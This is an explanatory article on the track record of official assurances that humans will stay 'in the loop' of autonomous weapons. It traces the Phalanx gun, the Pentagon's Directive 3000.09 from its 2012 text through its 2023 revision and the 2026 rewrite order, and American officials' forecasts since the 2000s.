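# The track record of predictions that humans will always remain in the loop

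## What it means to promise a human in the loop, and how such promises are checked

A human in the loop is a person who must act before an automated system can do a particular thing, such as fire a gun, place a trade or delete a post. The expression comes from control engineering. *The End of the Loop* (DiNapoli, 2026) recounts that a 1965 review of artificial intelligence for NASA already sorted control systems into those that ran without a person in the loop and those that contained one. The phrase has since spread to politics and public relations. Officials and companies often assure worried audiences that a person will keep control of the decision that matters, and have done so about weapons, financial markets, aircraft and online moderation. Many of these assurances are old enough to check against what happened later.

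Looking them up is harder than it sounds, because the same few words can cover very different arrangements.

### One gun, three settings

Writers on weapons usually distinguish three degrees of human control. With a human in the loop, the system cannot take a given action until a person initiates or approves it. With a human on the loop, the system acts by itself while a person watches and can stop it. With a human out of the loop, the system acts and nobody can approve or stop the action at the time. Human Rights Watch's *Losing Humanity* (2012), which called for a ban on fully autonomous weapons, used similar definitions.

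One machine can be switched between these positions. The Phalanx is a radar-guided gun that the US Navy first installed on a ship in 1980 as a last defence against missiles. It has three settings, according to The War Zone's *Sailors Talk To Phalanx CIWS As It Targets A 737*. On the fully manual setting, the operator controls the gun, for instance against a small boat that shows up on its cameras. On the semi-automatic setting, the computer finds and tracks a threat, but the gun does not fire until the operator approves. On the fully automatic setting, the computer searches, evaluates, fires and checks whether the target is gone, and the operator can break off the engagement.

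The first two settings put a human in the loop, and the automatic one puts a human on the loop. No setting is officially "out of the loop", but the automatic one may be in practice if the operator has too little time to step in.

People supervising a close-in air-defence weapon have a few seconds at most to intervene. In January 2024 the destroyer USS Gravely used its Phalanx against a Houthi cruise missile that had come within about a mile of it in the Red Sea (Lendon, *A Houthi missile was just seconds from hitting a US warship*, CNN). A missile flying a little below the speed of sound covers a nautical mile in roughly six seconds, so the crew would have had about that long left if the burst had missed. *Meaning-less Human Control* (Bode and Watts 2021) catalogued 28 air-defence systems and found that many of the short-range ones had reported response times of around six seconds, measured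 from detecting a target to engaging it in automatic mode. Human Rights Watch gives 4.5 seconds for the German Mantis gun. The US Navy is open about building such weapons for their speed, and its article *Close-in Weapons Systems* (Kunstmann 2025) describes automated responses "that exceed human reaction times".

The operator has those seconds to notice what the gun is doing, work out whether it is a mistake, and act. During the 1991 Gulf War, the frigate USS Jarrett had a Phalanx in automatic mode, presumably with the usual override. The gun hit the battleship USS Missouri after the Missouri launched a decoy against a feared missile attack. Nobody was hurt.

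Human Rights Watch counts a weapon as effectively out of the loop when supervision is this limited. Bode and Watts similarly argue that at machine speed, required approval can become a brief chance to veto. Accounts of C-RAM, the land version of the Phalanx that the US Army uses against rockets and mortar rounds, differ widely. *C-RAM transforms defense tactics* (Kenney 2012), an Army article, describes a human operator certifying the target, which is a human in the loop. But the military analyst Peter Singer, whom Human Rights Watch quotes, wrote that the operator really has only a veto and half a second to use it, which is barely a human on the loop.

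### Which decision is "the loop"?

DiNapoli, a US Army lawyer, thinks the Department of Defense should stop using the phrase "human in the loop". One of DiNapoli's main complaints is that nobody can say whether a person is in the loop until somebody has said where the loop starts and ends. For example, adaptive cruise control brakes and accelerates to keep a car's distance from the car in front. The same driver in the same car is in the loop if the decision is whether to use cruise control, but on the loop, watching, if the decision is how hard to brake at a given moment.

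The same ambiguity exists in weapons that predate modern AI. Providence's *How Much Human Oversight of Autonomous Weapons Is Necessary* (2024) describes the AMRAAM, an American air-to-air missile that entered service in 1991. A pilot identifies a hostile aircraft on radar and releases the missile. The missile flies to a set volume of sky, turns on its own radar, picks up the target and computes the intercept. The pilot is in the loop when the target is chosen, but not during the final approach.

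An operator of the Phalanx gun who sees too many missiles coming can turn on its automatic mode, as an interviewee explains in ChinaTalk's *Autonomous Weapons 101 + Dario v Hegseth*. If that counts as the decision to fire, then a person is in the loop for everything the gun does afterwards. In November 2014 Lord Astor of Hever, answering for the British Ministry of Defence, told Parliament that a few defensive systems such as Phalanx acquire their own targets, but that a human still had to authorise weapons release. Yet Watts, in *Written Evidence (AIW0014)*, told a parliamentary committee that in automatic mode the gun can detect, track and engage missiles without immediate human supervision. Both statements can be true only if turning on the automatic mode is itself the authorisation.

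DiNapoli cites the American jurist James Baker, who argues that a human is always in the loop in some manner, because a human writes the code and chooses to deploy the machine. DiNapoli also cites Anders Fogh Rasmussen, a former NATO secretary general, who considers a person who only gives the initial order to be out of the loop. By Baker's definition, a promise to keep a human in the loop could never be broken, while by Rasmussen's, many such promises were already broken when they were made. An article on The Cove, an Australian Army website, is closer to Baker's view. It calls "out of the loop" a bad definition, because even a land mine does what a person designed it to do.

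### Presence without understanding

DiNapoli's other main complaint is that the concept "contains no inherent, qualitative threshold for human involvement". It covers both someone who understands the inputs and shapes the result and someone who presses "fire" whenever a red light comes on. DiNapoli quotes a former C-RAM operator who said the human "just presses the button that gives the authorization to the weapon". Such approval may contribute very little when the person is also subject to automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking.

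DiNapoli uses the case of the destroyer USS John S. McCain to argue that talk of the loop draws attention to the person at the controls and away from the people who designed those controls. The ship hit a tanker near Singapore in 2017, and ten sailors died. The Navy's first investigation faulted the crew. Federal accident investigators later found that the design of the ship's touch-screen steering system had made the crew's errors more likely.

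DiNapoli proposes meaningful human control as a replacement. Many critics of autonomous weapons favour a version in which a person must understand a use of force and be able to prevent it. DiNapoli's looser version requires only that a person be able to understand a system's outcomes and shape them, if necessary through design and testing, even if they cannot always intervene at the end.

These are good criticisms, but the phrase still has meaning. Once a speaker has named the decision, "in the loop" means that a human must act before it takes effect, and an outsider with access to the records can check whether that person did. In 2021 Colonel Marc Pelini, who worked on defences against small drones at the Pentagon, told reporters that "we don't have the authority to have a human out of the loop". Reporters could learn from this that somebody had to act before a shot, but not how well the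 operator would understand the radar picture. A log can record a button press, but it gives much weaker evidence of understanding. A promise to keep a human in the loop therefore sets a fairly low minimum, but people can detect when it is broken.

### Descriptions, policies and forecasts

Lord Astor and Colonel Pelini were not making the same kind of statement, and neither of them was strictly predicting anything.

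Lord Astor was describing present practice when he said that in British operations "every release of weapons is authorised by a human". Whether that was true in November 2014 doesn't depend on what weapons Britain buys later. Pelini was reporting a policy then in force. If crews broke that rule or their superiors replaced it, his statement would not become a failed prediction.

A forecast differs in that events can prove it wrong. In 2011 the US Department of Defense wrote, in a passage that Human Rights Watch quotes, that "for the foreseeable future" decisions over the use of force "will be retained under human control in unmanned systems". In 2024, by contrast, Craig Martell, then the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, raised the question of whether there would always be a human in the loop for every autonomous decision, and answered, "I don't think that's possible anymore."

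Some statements fall between these kinds. Britain's Ministry of Defence, also in 2011, said it "currently has no intention" of developing weapons that would work with no person in the chain of command and control. The ministry was reporting its intention, and "currently" left it free to change that intention later. Human Rights Watch praised the British and American statements at the time but added that neither ruled out a change of policy.

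People often mistake a promise of human responsibility for a promise to keep a human in the loop. Kathleen Hicks, as US deputy secretary of defense, said, "There is always a human responsible for the use of force." An article in War Room, the online journal of the US Army War College, took this to mean that lethal decisions would keep a human in the loop under current policy. But a commander can be responsible for a weapon without approving each of its targets, and current policy can lapse.

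Speakers also commonly confuse statements about current policy with predictions. Providence describes Defense Department officials at one conference after another assuring the audience that policy would "always" keep a human in the loop, though no such policy existed for conventional weapons. (The actual standard is "appropriate levels of human judgment", with no level fixed.) Horowitz (2025), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems*, found the same nonexistent requirement in remarks by Pentagon officials, think tanks and world leaders. When an official answers a question about the future with a statement about the present, people understandably hear a forecast. It would still be unfair to count the official's answer as a failed prediction. It is fairer to record what happened to the practice separately from whether anyone predicted wrongly.

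### Testing an assurance

Judging an assurance takes six facts: who spoke, when, in what exact words, about which decision, for how long, and what happened afterwards.

The wording of a forecast and the decision it covers usually cause the most trouble in checking it. The American forecast of 2011 covered the use of force and "the choice of which individual targets to engage", but only in unmanned systems. A Phalanx gun on a crewed destroyer arguably falls outside that scope, so its automatic mode, already three decades old by then, does not refute the forecast. The forecast's duration is a bigger problem, because "the foreseeable future" has no end date at which the forecast could be judged.

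Six labels cover the possible outcomes. To see how they differ, suppose a navy once promised that a sailor would approve every burst from its Phalanx guns.

| Label | When it applies | The navy's promise |
|---|---|---|
| Kept | People still make the decision that the assurance covered, for as long as it covered it | A sailor still approves every burst |
| Narrowed | People still make the decision, but in fewer situations | A sailor approves bursts at aircraft, and the gun engages missiles automatically |
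| Kept in wording only | The speaker repeats the words while the human's part shrinks to something the words did not originally mean | The navy now counts switching on the automatic mode as approval |
| Abandoned | The practice ends and the speaker drops or withdraws the assurance | The navy announces that its guns will run automatically |
| Reversed | The speaker removes the humans and later brings them back | After an accident the navy restores approval for every burst |
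| Unverifiable | The public evidence cannot settle what happened | The navy keeps the gun's settings secret |

A single counterexample can break a promise that humans will always remain in the loop. Because the promise has no end date, we can only ever say that it has been kept so far, as of a particular date.

### Limits of the method

When an operator approves every shot as promised, it doesn't make the news, but a gun that fires on a friendly battleship does. People who collect cases also choose them for particular purposes. Human Rights Watch was arguing for a ban. Bode and Watts chose some of their 28 systems because they had been involved in airliner disasters, and others because campaigners thought them unproblematic. That selection makes sense for studying how operators lose control, but dividing the number of disasters by 28 would not give a failure rate.

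Military secrecy, by contrast, can hide broken promises. In Military Times' *A Houthi missile got within a nautical mile of USS Gravely* (2024), the official who confirmed the Gravely's engagement would not say why the ship had used its last-ditch gun when it carried longer-range weapons. The gun's mode setting would be more useful to know, but navies do not usually publish it. Bode and Watts warn that much of the technical detail on air defences is not public, that manufacturers and ministries seldom publicise failed tests, and that crews' operating rules keep changing. A weapon may also have an automatic mode that its crews never use.

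So what a weapon can do is poor evidence of how it is used, and evidence of how it is used is often second-hand. The defence company Anduril has marketed its Altius drone as having an operator on the loop. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* reports that in the field a person must approve each engagement, which would be a human in the loop, but its source is an interview with Anduril's chief executive. The same article found no reports that the US military has deployed offensive, fully autonomous weapons, and no direct Pentagon statement that it hasn't deployed them.

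Hand-picked cases cannot show what percentage of assurances were broken, even with perfect evidence on each case. No list exists of all the assurances ever given, so if someone gathered twenty and found twelve broken, the figure of 60 per cent would depend on where that person had looked. It is also unclear how to count assurances, since an official who repeats one sentence at fifty conferences could be said to have made one promise or fifty.

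## The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons, 2012 to 2026

When American officials say that a human will stay in the loop, they often have in mind Department of Defense Directive 3000.09. A directive is an internal order that the deputy secretary of defense signs and the armed services and defense agencies must follow. It is not a law, and it does not bind the CIA, which has also taken part in armed drone operations. The department issued Directive 3000.09 in November 2012, amended it lightly in May 2017 and replaced it in January 2023. In June 2026 President Trump ordered another rewrite.

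The three texts, all public, set a loosely worded standard for human judgment and require a review by senior officials, from which many weapons are exempt. None of them requires a person to approve each attack, and none uses the phrase "in the loop".

### The 2012 text

The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2012) sorts weapons by who picks the target. Once activated, an autonomous weapon system "can select and engage targets without further intervention by a human operator". A semi-autonomous one should engage only targets or specific groups of targets that a human operator has selected.

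Under the directive's definition, a Phalanx gun in automatic mode is an autonomous weapon even while a sailor watches it, because the definition includes weapons that people supervise and can override. The software in a semi-autonomous weapon may find targets, rank them, time the shot and steer the munition, as long as a person chooses what to hit. Missiles that lock on only after launch also count as semi-autonomous if crews follow procedures that make it likely the seeker will detect only the target they chose. The AMRAAM seems to qualify as semi-autonomous on this basis.

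The department required designers of both classes of weapon to give commanders and operators the means "to exercise appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". This rule governs design and does not require anyone to exercise that judgment for each shot. The directive also does not specify what level is appropriate. According to Just Security, American diplomats at the United Nations explained in 2016 that the vagueness was deliberate, because the right amount of judgment depends on where the weapon is operating.

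The directive's firmer requirements are procedural. An autonomous weapon that fits no exemption needs approval twice, before formal development and again before fielding. In 2012 the under secretary for policy, the under secretary for acquisition and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff all had to approve it. Over the two rounds they had to check 11 requirements, including realistic testing, controls that a trained operator can readily understand, and a legal review.

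Semi-autonomous weapons do not need this senior review. Neither do supervised autonomous weapons that defend a crewed base, ship or vehicle against very fast or very numerous attacks, provided they do not select people as targets. The Phalanx fits this exemption. Autonomous weapons that use only non-lethal, non-kinetic force against equipment, as in some kinds of electronic attack, are also exempt.

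If a semi-autonomous weapon on an uncrewed vehicle lost contact with its operator, the department allowed it to attack only targets that an authorised person had already selected.

In cases of urgent military need, the three reviewing officials could ask the deputy secretary to waive all of the senior review except the legal part. A weapon that received this waiver still had to meet the judgment standard, but the three officials did not have to verify that it did.

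### Neither a ban nor a loop

Suppose that in 2013 the Army had wanted a drone that would fly over a battlefield and kill enemy soldiers with nobody supervising it. The directive would have classed the drone as an autonomous weapon, and no exemption would have covered it. The Army would have had to convince the three officials, twice, that commanders could exercise appropriate judgment over the drone, perhaps by deciding when and where to release it. The drone would also have had to pass the tests and the legal review. If it had passed and the officials had agreed, nothing else in the directive would have stopped the Army from fielding it.

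Gregory Allen, an analyst at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, explained in the center's 2022 paper *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* that the directive neither bans autonomous weapons nor requires a human in the loop. He added that the phrase "human in the loop" never appears in Defense Department policy.

Allen gives Colonel Pelini as one example of the confusion. In 2021, Pelini said that existing department policy required a human to stay in the loop. Allen says he was "simply wrong". The mistake is strange because Pelini was working on drone defences, and a supervised automatic gun that protects a base from drones could skip even the senior review. Two months later, Mike Murray, a four-star general, described current policy much as Pelini had.

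Opponents of autonomous weapons had misread the directive from the beginning. In 2012, *New US policy*, a notice from Stop Killer Robots, the main campaign for a ban, reported that the Pentagon now required a human always to be "in-the-loop" for decisions about lethal force. The campaign's *Review of US Policy on Killer Robots* (2013) listed this as a "basic requirement" of the directive. The Pentagon had never written such a rule, but both officers who wanted to reassure the public and campaigners who wanted to hold the Pentagon to its word could cite it.

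The mistake was easy to make because practice seemed to match it for years. In 2019 a department spokesperson said that no weapon had yet been required to go through the senior review. Allen takes this as evidence of how demanding the review is, since no part of the department had even tried to pass it. Breaking Defense's *DoD's clarified AI policy flashes 'green light' for robotic weapons* (2023) offers two other explanations: either no proposed weapon had the features that trigger a review, or the department had waived the review for any that did. Confusion about the process is another possibility. Paul Scharre, who led the group that drafted the 2012 directive, notes in *DoD Autonomous Weapons Policy* (2023) that the original text left it unclear where an office should go to start a review, or even to ask whether it needed one.

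Outsiders cannot tell which of these is right. When campaigners asked in January 2023 whether any weapon had gone through the review, an official declined to discuss individual weapons. An empty record is therefore weak evidence that the review held back any weapon.

### The 2017 change

The amended copy of the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2012), dated May 2017, describes its changes as administrative updates to titles and references, and nearly all of them are. The definitions, the judgment standard, the review, the exemptions and the waiver are unchanged.

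But the 2017 text also removed an expiry provision. The original required the department to reissue the directive, cancel it or certify it as current within five years. If the department did none of these, the directive would expire on 21 November 2022. Removing the provision made little practical difference, because a general Pentagon rule still requires the department to update or cancel every directive within ten years. An official who cites the directive in support of the word "always" is therefore relying on a document that must be updated or cancelled at least once a decade.

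### What changed in January 2023

The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) is one and a half times as long as the original but keeps its structure. The clauses most directly related to human control compare as follows.

| Provision | November 2012 | January 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomous weapon | Needs no further intervention by "a human operator" | Needs no further intervention by "an operator", defined as a person |
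| Judgment standard | Designs "shall" allow appropriate levels of human judgment | Designs "will" allow appropriate levels of human judgment |
| Senior reviewers | Under secretaries for policy and for acquisition; chairman of the Joint Chiefs | Under secretary for policy; vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs; the research under secretary before development, the acquisition one before fielding |
| Exempt semi-autonomous weapons | Those that, on uncrewed vehicles, pick no new targets after losing contact | Those with no autonomous mode |
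| Exempt supervised defences | Weapons protecting crewed bases, and weapons on board crewed vehicles and ships | The same, plus remote defence over a network and defence of uncrewed vehicles and vessels |
| Waiver | Three officials ask together; the legal review stays | Any one of four officials may ask; the clause no longer protects the legal review |
| Expiry | November 2022 unless renewed | No date in the text |

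The 2023 directive dropped the word "human" before "operator", but software still cannot count as an operator, because the glossary defines one as "a person who operates a platform or weapon system". The 2012 glossary had also defined an operator as a person, so "human" was redundant. The department kept the word "human" in the judgment standard.

The revised directive also changed "shall" to "will". Human Rights Watch (2023) objected that "shall" signals a legal obligation and "will" does not. An official replied that nobody had intended a change of meaning, and the department's style guide does tell writers not to use "shall". The 2012 text had already used both words for its requirements.

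Human Rights Watch also noticed that the department had deleted several references to "control", a word that American diplomats have resisted in international talks. Most of the deleted passages were about losing control of a weapon, often to "unauthorized parties" such as hackers. The new text still requires designers to guard against interference by such parties. The official said that "control" had raised questions about how it differed from "judgment". This explanation is plausible, but it also suits a government that would rather not accept control as the standard.

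The new definition of "unintended engagement" still includes "unacceptable levels of collateral damage", as the old one did. This mostly answers another objection from Human Rights Watch, which feared that the definition would cover only force aimed at the wrong target and leave out other harm to civilians. The organisation omitted the words about collateral damage when it quoted the definition.

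Other wording changes are substantive. In 2012 testing had to "ensure" that weapons worked as expected, while in 2023 it has to "provide sufficient confidence", which Scharre calls a softer requirement. The department also changed the definition of target selection from determining that a target "is to be engaged" in 2012 to identifying a target "for engagement" in 2023. This could matter because the definition of an autonomous weapon depends on the word "select". Identifying a target is a smaller step than deciding to engage it, so the new definition might bring more weapons into the autonomous class. It might instead make it easier for a person to count as having selected a semi-autonomous weapon's target, and the directive does not settle which effect it has.

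#### Where the rules loosened

The 2023 text loosens the directive most in its exemptions from senior review. The old rules exempted a supervised autonomous weapon only if it was defending a place or vehicle with people in it. Scharre explains that this put people next to the weapon, where they could physically shut it down if it malfunctioned. The new text also exempts networked weapons that defend a base from another location, and supervised weapons that defend uncrewed vehicles and vessels. The Navy could now put an automatic air-defence system on an uncrewed ship without first getting a senior official's approval.

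A weapon protecting a crewed ship has to be countering a fast or massed attack, but the exemption for uncrewed vehicles has no such condition. Zachary Kallenborn, a policy fellow at George Mason University, told Breaking Defense that the word "defending" was "doing a ton of work". He imagined a robot dog that carries supplies and has an autonomous cannon to protect itself. If it wandered near a column of enemy tanks, it could open fire on the theory that it was defending itself against equipment, although tanks usually have people inside.

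Breaking Defense concluded that if the network failed, a remote weapon could go on firing with no supervisor on site and none able to see what it was doing. The directive is less clear. The exemption covers only weapons whose design gives operators "the ability to intervene and terminate engagements", and one could argue that a weapon without a working link no longer qualifies. But the text has no rule for a failed link, and the department dropped the 2012 condition about lost communications, which had applied to semi-autonomous weapons on uncrewed vehicles. A drone built to choose its own targets after losing contact would now have an autonomous mode, so it would normally need the senior review, though it might not if its job were defensive.

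The waiver became easier to request. Scharre points out that "and" became "or" in the list of officials, so one of them can now request it alone. The deputy secretary still has to grant it. The directive also dropped the clause that prevented the legal review from being waived, although a separate paragraph still requires the services to carry out legal reviews of all such weapons.

#### Where the rules tightened

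The department also closed some gaps. The 2012 text required autonomous weapons to finish their engagements within a time that matched the commander's intentions. The new text adds a geographic limit, which Scharre takes to mean that the Pentagon cannot field an autonomous weapon with no bounds in time and space. Reviewers now check 14 requirements instead of 11, including whether the design accounts for risks to people and things that are not targets. If the military substantially changes an approved weapon's algorithms, missions or target types, the weapon must be reviewed again. Officials who decide that a weapon is exempt must document the decision.

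Scharre considers the new definition of "specific target group" the most significant clarification. A semi-autonomous weapon may attack a group of targets that an operator has selected, but in 2012 the department did not explain how broad that group could be. An operator who told a munition to destroy any tank of a given model might have claimed to have "selected" them all. The 2023 text allows the group to be a particular formation of tanks, but not a general class or a particular model. A munition that searches for a type of tank is therefore an autonomous weapon, whatever its maker calls it.

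Hard cases remain. In a hypothetical from Just Security, a brigade sends a swarm of drones after a tank formation that scouts saw 20 minutes earlier. By the time the drones arrive, the tanks have scattered to find cover. If the drones search the area and attack the tanks one at a time, it is unclear whether they are still attacking the group that a person selected.

### Clarification or missed opportunity

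Pentagon officials played down the revision. Michael Horowitz, who oversaw it, called it "not a major policy change" in Breaking Defense's *DoD’s update to autonomous weapons policy accounts for AI’s ‘dramatic’ future role*, and added that the directive "does not prohibit the development of any particular weapon system". Another official described it as "a clarification, not a major change" in the Department of Defense's news story. Horowitz attributed the revision's timing to the ten-year deadline.

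Human Rights Watch agreed that little had changed and called the new directive a missed opportunity. In the decade since 2012, more than 70 countries had come to support a treaty on autonomous weapons, and campaigners wanted the United States to prohibit weapons that work without meaningful human control and weapons that target people. The directive prohibits neither, and it still does not define the "appropriate level" of judgment.

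Other observers saw the clarity as a kind of permission. Michael Klare of the Arms Control Association, a Washington group that monitors weapons policy, told Breaking Defense that the revision was meant to give commanders and project managers a "green light", because they would now know which criteria they had to meet.

The officials are right that the central standard of human judgment did not change, but the revision did more than clarify the exemptions. A supervised autonomous gun on an uncrewed boat needed approval from three senior officials in 2012 and no longer does under the 2023 text. The old directive could be read as an assurance that such weapons would have either people beside them or the approval of senior officials, and the revision narrowed that assurance. The wording of the judgment standard has lasted through every version, but the department never fixed the level of judgment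 required and does not discuss individual reviews, so outsiders cannot verify whether weapons have met the standard.

### The June 2026 statement

In June 2026 a Defense Department official told NOTUS, a Washington news outlet, that the department's established policies included keeping a human "always in the loop" for critical decisions. The official also said the position in Directive 3000.09 was that "a human operator has always been in the loop" whenever the military uses autonomous capabilities. NOTUS reported the statement in *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, which covered fears that Trump's rewrite would weaken human control.

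This description of the directive is wrong. The version in force that month defines an autonomous weapon as one that needs no human intervention once it is switched on, and sets out how such a weapon can be approved or exempted from the review. It contains no claim about what operators have always done.

The official's statement can be read more charitably. The directive requires the people who authorise, direct or operate these weapons to take appropriate care and obey the law of war. If "in the loop" means only that some person decided to use the weapon, as in James Baker's broad definition, the statement is true but the public learns very little from it. Or the official may have confused being in the loop with being responsible, since the statement ends by making the operator and the chain of command responsible for lawful use.

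The historical claim is also weak. The Phalanx gun that hit the USS Missouri in 1991 was in automatic mode, so humans have "always" been in the loop only if turning on that mode counts as being in it.

The error could also mislead people following the rewrite. Those who believe the directive has a human-in-the-loop rule will watch for the Pentagon to delete it and feel reassured when that doesn't happen. But a new version could still remove the senior review, the limits on time and area, the definition of a target group or the judgment standard.

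### The order to rewrite

Trump's order, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), gives the secretary of war (the administration's title for the defense secretary) 90 days to issue an update to Directive 3000.09 and requires a review of the directive every year after that. The department used to revisit the policy about once a decade.

The memorandum gives few details about what the update should contain. The new directive must ensure the "deliberate adoption" of AI systems that respect the chain of command, and it must fit the administration's wider policy of faster adoption, use of commercial technology, reliable and controllable systems, and accountable commanders. The memorandum mentions neither the judgment standard nor the loop. The nearest thing to a standard for human control is a definition of "controllability" as the ability to "monitor the operation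 and outcomes of a system" and to "take corrective action as needed". At most this describes a human on the loop, because someone who corrects a system after seeing the outcome may be acting after the weapon has fired.

Observers disagreed about how worried to be. The privacy group EPIC expressed its concern in the title of *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026). Senator Ruben Gallego, an Arizona Democrat, wrote to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth to ask what was going into the update, and told NOTUS that taking humans out of such decisions would make it easier to go to war. Horowitz, by then out of government, was less concerned because he trusted the military to want weapons that work reliably. The memorandum does not order the removal of any safeguard in the directive, but it directs agencies to eliminate "unnecessary barriers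 to rapid deployment", and an impatient official could well consider a two-stage senior review one of these barriers.

EPIC dates the memorandum to 5 June 2026, so the 90 days ended around 3 September. Just Security described the update as pending in July, and it is not clear whether the department has since issued the new version. Some of the policy may stay secret, because the memorandum also calls for a classified annex.

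### Congress and the new command

Five days after the memorandum, the Senate Armed Services Committee finished its draft of the National Defense Authorization Act for fiscal year 2027, the annual bill that sets defense policy. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) describes the draft's section on autonomous weapons. Two Democratic senators, Jack Reed and Chris Coons, had introduced most of that section's language, and the committee's Republican majority accepted it.

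The draft bill uses the directive's central phrase but would require the department to "ensure personnel exercise appropriate levels of human judgment", whereas the directive requires designers to make that judgment possible. A weapon with a well-designed override that nobody ever had time to use might therefore comply with the directive but not with the bill. Neither document gives "appropriate" a fixed meaning.

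The rest of the section sets more concrete requirements. Human operators would have to be able to supervise the weapons, intervene or end an engagement, and fall back on manual control through a fail-safe, and controllers would need adequate monitoring data. This comes close to making a human on the loop a legal minimum, which the directive has never done, but it would still not put a human in the loop. The committee is not hostile to these weapons, and in the same draft it urges the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of the technology.

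The record-keeping rules may matter most for anyone trying to check official assurances. The military would have to record the data and logic behind a weapon's selection of targets, and maintain a repository of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. NOTUS reports that the department would also have to report incidents involving autonomous weapons to Congress. Legislators with access to this information, at least, would have some evidence for checking claims about human judgment that are unverifiable today. However, the Pentagon's operational testing office would have to evaluate the weapons, and the administration's budget request would cut that office's funding by two-thirds.

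The bill would also write the directive's review process into law, so changing it would take an act of Congress rather than a directive reissued by a deputy secretary. Horowitz told NOTUS that Congress could make a difference by legislating on the "centrality of the human" in decisions to use force.

None of this is law yet. The bill had not reached the Senate floor when NOTUS reported on it. The House of Representatives writes its own version, and the two chambers must agree on a single text before the president can sign it. It is unclear whether the House version has matching rules, or how far either bill has moved since the summer.

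Meanwhile the Pentagon is reorganising itself to use many more autonomous weapons. On 30 September 2026 Hegseth announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command, a four-star headquarters that would bring together the military's scattered drone programmes. The Senate committee's draft proposes a similar command for robotics and autonomous systems. Under a memo of 30 November, reported in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026), the Pentagon is to send Trump its choice of commander by 7 January 2027, and the command is to begin operating by 1 October that year. A new command of this kind needs authority from Congress, but according to the memo, the secretary "can delegate available authorities as necessary" if legislation does not come.

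The command's mission is to build and sustain cheap uncrewed systems in large numbers. Under the 2023 exemptions, the defensive weapons of these vehicles and vessels can select and fire on equipment without senior review.

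## What American, British and French officials promised about weapons

Well before the 2012 directive, American officials were assuring people that humans would stay in the loop. Singer (2009) reported in *In the Loop?* that soldiers and military specialists tended to change the subject when it came up or "speak in absolutes". Eliot Cohen, who had served in the State Department under George W. Bush, said that "people will always want humans in the loop". An Air Force captain wrote in the service's professional journal that moving people out of danger would not take them out of the loop. Noah Shachtman, who edited *Wired* magazine's military coverage, had heard the line so often that it reminded him of brainwashing. But he found the repetition understandable because it kept people calm and few soldiers wanted to hand their main skill to machines.

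Singer compared these assurances with what the Pentagon was studying. In 2004 Army researchers found that ground robots with a "quickdraw" response were much more effective than unarmed ones that had to call in fire from elsewhere. A 2005 Joint Forces Command report had the subtitle "Taking the Human Out of the Loop". In 2006 a safety group in the defense secretary's office discussed letting armed robots destroy enemy weapons by themselves, but not shoot at suspected fighters. The next year the Army asked for proposals for a system capable of "fully autonomous engagement without human intervention".

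These papers show that parts of the military were interested in removing people, but not that the military had decided to do it. The 2005 report was also a poor forecast, at least for the United States. It suggested that autonomous robots would be the norm on the battlefield by 2025, but in July 2026 Just Security still knew of no report that the US military had deployed an offensive weapon of this kind.

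Singer's argument about exceptions has held up better. Each exception is reasonable by itself, but a rule with enough of them is no longer absolute. At the time, the Army planned to have two soldiers supervise ten ground robots, which would still need permission to fire. But researchers had found that an operator's performance fell by half, on average, when controlling two drones instead of one, so there was pressure to let the robots do more. Enemies could also jam the link that carried the permission, and even officers who disliked taking people out of the loop wanted a backup for a robot that had lost contact. Some attacks also come too fast for anyone to approve the response. Companies had already built robots that automatically pointed a laser at a sniper, and one officer observed that such a robot could also shoot the sniper.

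Singer also doubted that a person in the loop was much protection. In 1988 the cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner, killing all 290 people on board. The ship's Aegis air-defence system was in semi-automatic mode, its least autonomous setting, and the crew authorised the shot. According to Singer, the crew trusted the computer's label for the aircraft over data that showed it was civilian. The Navy's investigators put more of the blame on the crew, who they said had misread accurate data under stress. On either account, the crew's approval would have satisfied a promise to keep a human in the loop.

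### Plans and forecasts, 2009 to 2016

Military planners were more candid than the military's spokespeople. On 23 June 2009 the secretary of the Air Force and its chief of staff approved a long-range plan for drones, according to the U.S. Air Force's *Air Force leaders roll out UAS flight plan* (2009). The plan, the U.S. Air Force's *United States Air Force Unmanned Aircraft Systems Flight Plan 2009-2047* (2009), predicted that advances in AI would let aircraft make combat decisions "without necessarily requiring human input". Engadget's *US Air Force says decision-making attack drones will be here by 2047* (2009) summarised the human role as monitoring with the authority to override, which is known as being on the loop. The attraction was speed, since drones that needed little human input would "greatly shorten decision time", according to a passage quoted in Air & Space Forces Magazine.

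General William Fraser, the Air Force's vice chief of staff, presented the plan to the public that July. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Persistence-Plus Cockpit* quoted him as saying that "highly skilled airmen" were "at the heart of these unmanned systems". He did not mention who would decide to fire, and airmen who only supervised could still be at the heart of the system, but a listener could easily have taken his words as a promise that airmen would go on making the decisions. In February 2014, 33 years before the plan's end date, the Air Force replaced it with *RPA Vector*.

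The Pentagon's plan for all the services, the Department of Defense's *FY2009–2034 Unmanned Systems Integrated Roadmap*, was more cautious. The department expected a human operator to keep the decision to fire from an uncrewed system for a significant period, until it had resolved the legal and safety questions. The next edition, the *Unmanned Systems Integrated Roadmap FY2011-2036*, forecast that people would control the use of force "for the foreseeable future". It also called for more autonomy to save manpower and reduce the department's "reliance on full-time high-speed communications links". More autonomy is compatible with human control of force as long as the autonomy is in flying and navigation. But a crew can approve a shot only over a working link, so a drone built to operate without one will eventually have to fire without approval or hold its fire.

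In March 2016 Robert Work, the deputy secretary of defense, said that the United States would not delegate lethal authority to a machine. He made an exception for things that happen faster than people can react, such as cyberattacks and electronic warfare. He also worried that a rival might be more willing to delegate, in which case the Pentagon would have to decide how to compete.

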